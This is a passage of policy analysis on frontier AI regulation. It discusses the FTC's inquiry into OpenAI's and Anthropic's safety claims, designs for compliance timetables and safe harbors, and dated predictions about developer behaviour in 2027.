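A company can also face legal trouble for what it says about its own safety work, because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer announces that it tests whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, then skips the test for one model, it may have deceived its customers. A rival that never tested anything, and never said it did, has made no false statement.

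The risk became more concrete in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September, Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC was investigating both companies amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not been public before. In October the FTC demanded documents from both, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to 50 pages and covered safeguards and marketing materials as well as incidents. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that Anthropic expects it may face significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

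The FTC has not shown that either company misled anyone, but its inquiry gives every developer a reason to make its safety promises less specific. A framework that says a company "aims to" test its models is harder to use against the company than one that names the tests and the results that would stop a release. This weakens the signalling argument for early compliance, because a careless company can make vague promises too.

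Staying silent is also risky, since undisclosed incidents helped attract the scrutiny. Once a law requires every large developer to publish a framework, none can avoid making claims. A developer that publishes early bears the risk of making those claims alone until the law requires its competitors to publish too.

### Designing a timetable

Legislators could use a short delay for duties that most developers already perform. California gave developers three months, which is less than the recent gap between two model releases. A longer delay would have left several more models outside the law and produced little extra preparation. But such a law may require only what the leading companies find easy. Nearly all companies can then comply while changing almost nothing, although a newcomer would have to write everything from scratch in the same three months.

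Interim milestones suit expensive work such as security. A law with a two-year delay might require a developer to identify its security weaknesses within six months, pass a break-in test run by outsiders within fifteen, and meet the full standard by the end of the two years. Car emissions fell fastest when a target was near, so closer milestones should help. But if the first milestone requires only a plan, developers will produce good plans and may not improve their security. Legislators also have to choose the milestones when they pass the law, and by the last one developers may have released four or five new models with different weaknesses.

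A third design protects companies that act early. The EU's code of practice already offers signatories some legal certainty, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains, and the AI Office concentrated on helping them in the first year. A US law could go further by shielding honest mistakes in early disclosures from penalties, or by creating a fast approval process for joint safety projects.

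Such protection could also shelter companies that deserve to be punished. One of the Chamber's experts pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The protection would have to exclude statements that a company knew were false, and agreements on prices or release dates. The agreement to slow down that some developers most want would therefore be unprotected, but the protection would still remove part of the penalty for being first to publish.

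Finally, a law can start a duty a fixed time after the relevant standard is published, which would suit audits. Suppose a law sets a deadline 18 months after enactment and the standard is expected at month 12, leaving companies six months to prepare. If the standard is published at month 17 instead, they have one month. Starting the duty six months after publication would move the deadline to month 23.

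Companies could gain time by working slowly on the standard. The Commission's first proposal for delaying the high-risk rules had the same weakness. The risk is serious for frontier AI because a few developers have much of the expertise needed to write the standard. A final date that applies whether or not the standard exists, say month 24, limits the delay, but the rules may then take effect before the standard is ready.

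No single design suits every duty. The American Enterprise Institute argues that regulation should start with required transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The record supports a short delay before transparency duties take effect. It contains much less evidence that transparency improves security or restrains releases, so a legislature that wants those results will need separate duties with their own dates.

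### Predictions that could prove wrong

These predictions are also inferences. They assume that the current dates hold and that no federal law overrides the states.

| By | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | No well-known large developer has failed to register in New York | The state names one that has |
| 31 March 2027 | Most large developers use one framework for both California and New York | Most have a separate framework for New York |
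| 30 June 2027 | Fewer than half of large developers have announced an independent audit against the Illinois rules | Half or more have |
| 2 August 2027 | In the EU, developers have withdrawn most of the pre-August 2025 models that they run themselves | Most are still available, with new training summaries |
| 31 December 2027 | No large developer has held back a finished model for more than six months on its own, except after a serious incident | One does so and gives safety as its reason |
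| 31 December 2027 | Changes to frameworks during 2027 have weakened more conditions for stopping than they have strengthened | The reverse |

The audit prediction is the most useful for comparing the explanations. If several developers commission audits early, reputation or political influence matters more than the cost explanation implies. If a developer also campaigns to make its own audit method the official one, that would be evidence for the political explanation.

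The last prediction is harder to interpret. Developers might weaken their promises because of the FTC's inquiry, because a competitor has moved ahead, or because they have learned that a condition was badly designed. California requires developers to justify such changes, so researchers can compare the stated reasons with what was happening to the company at the time.
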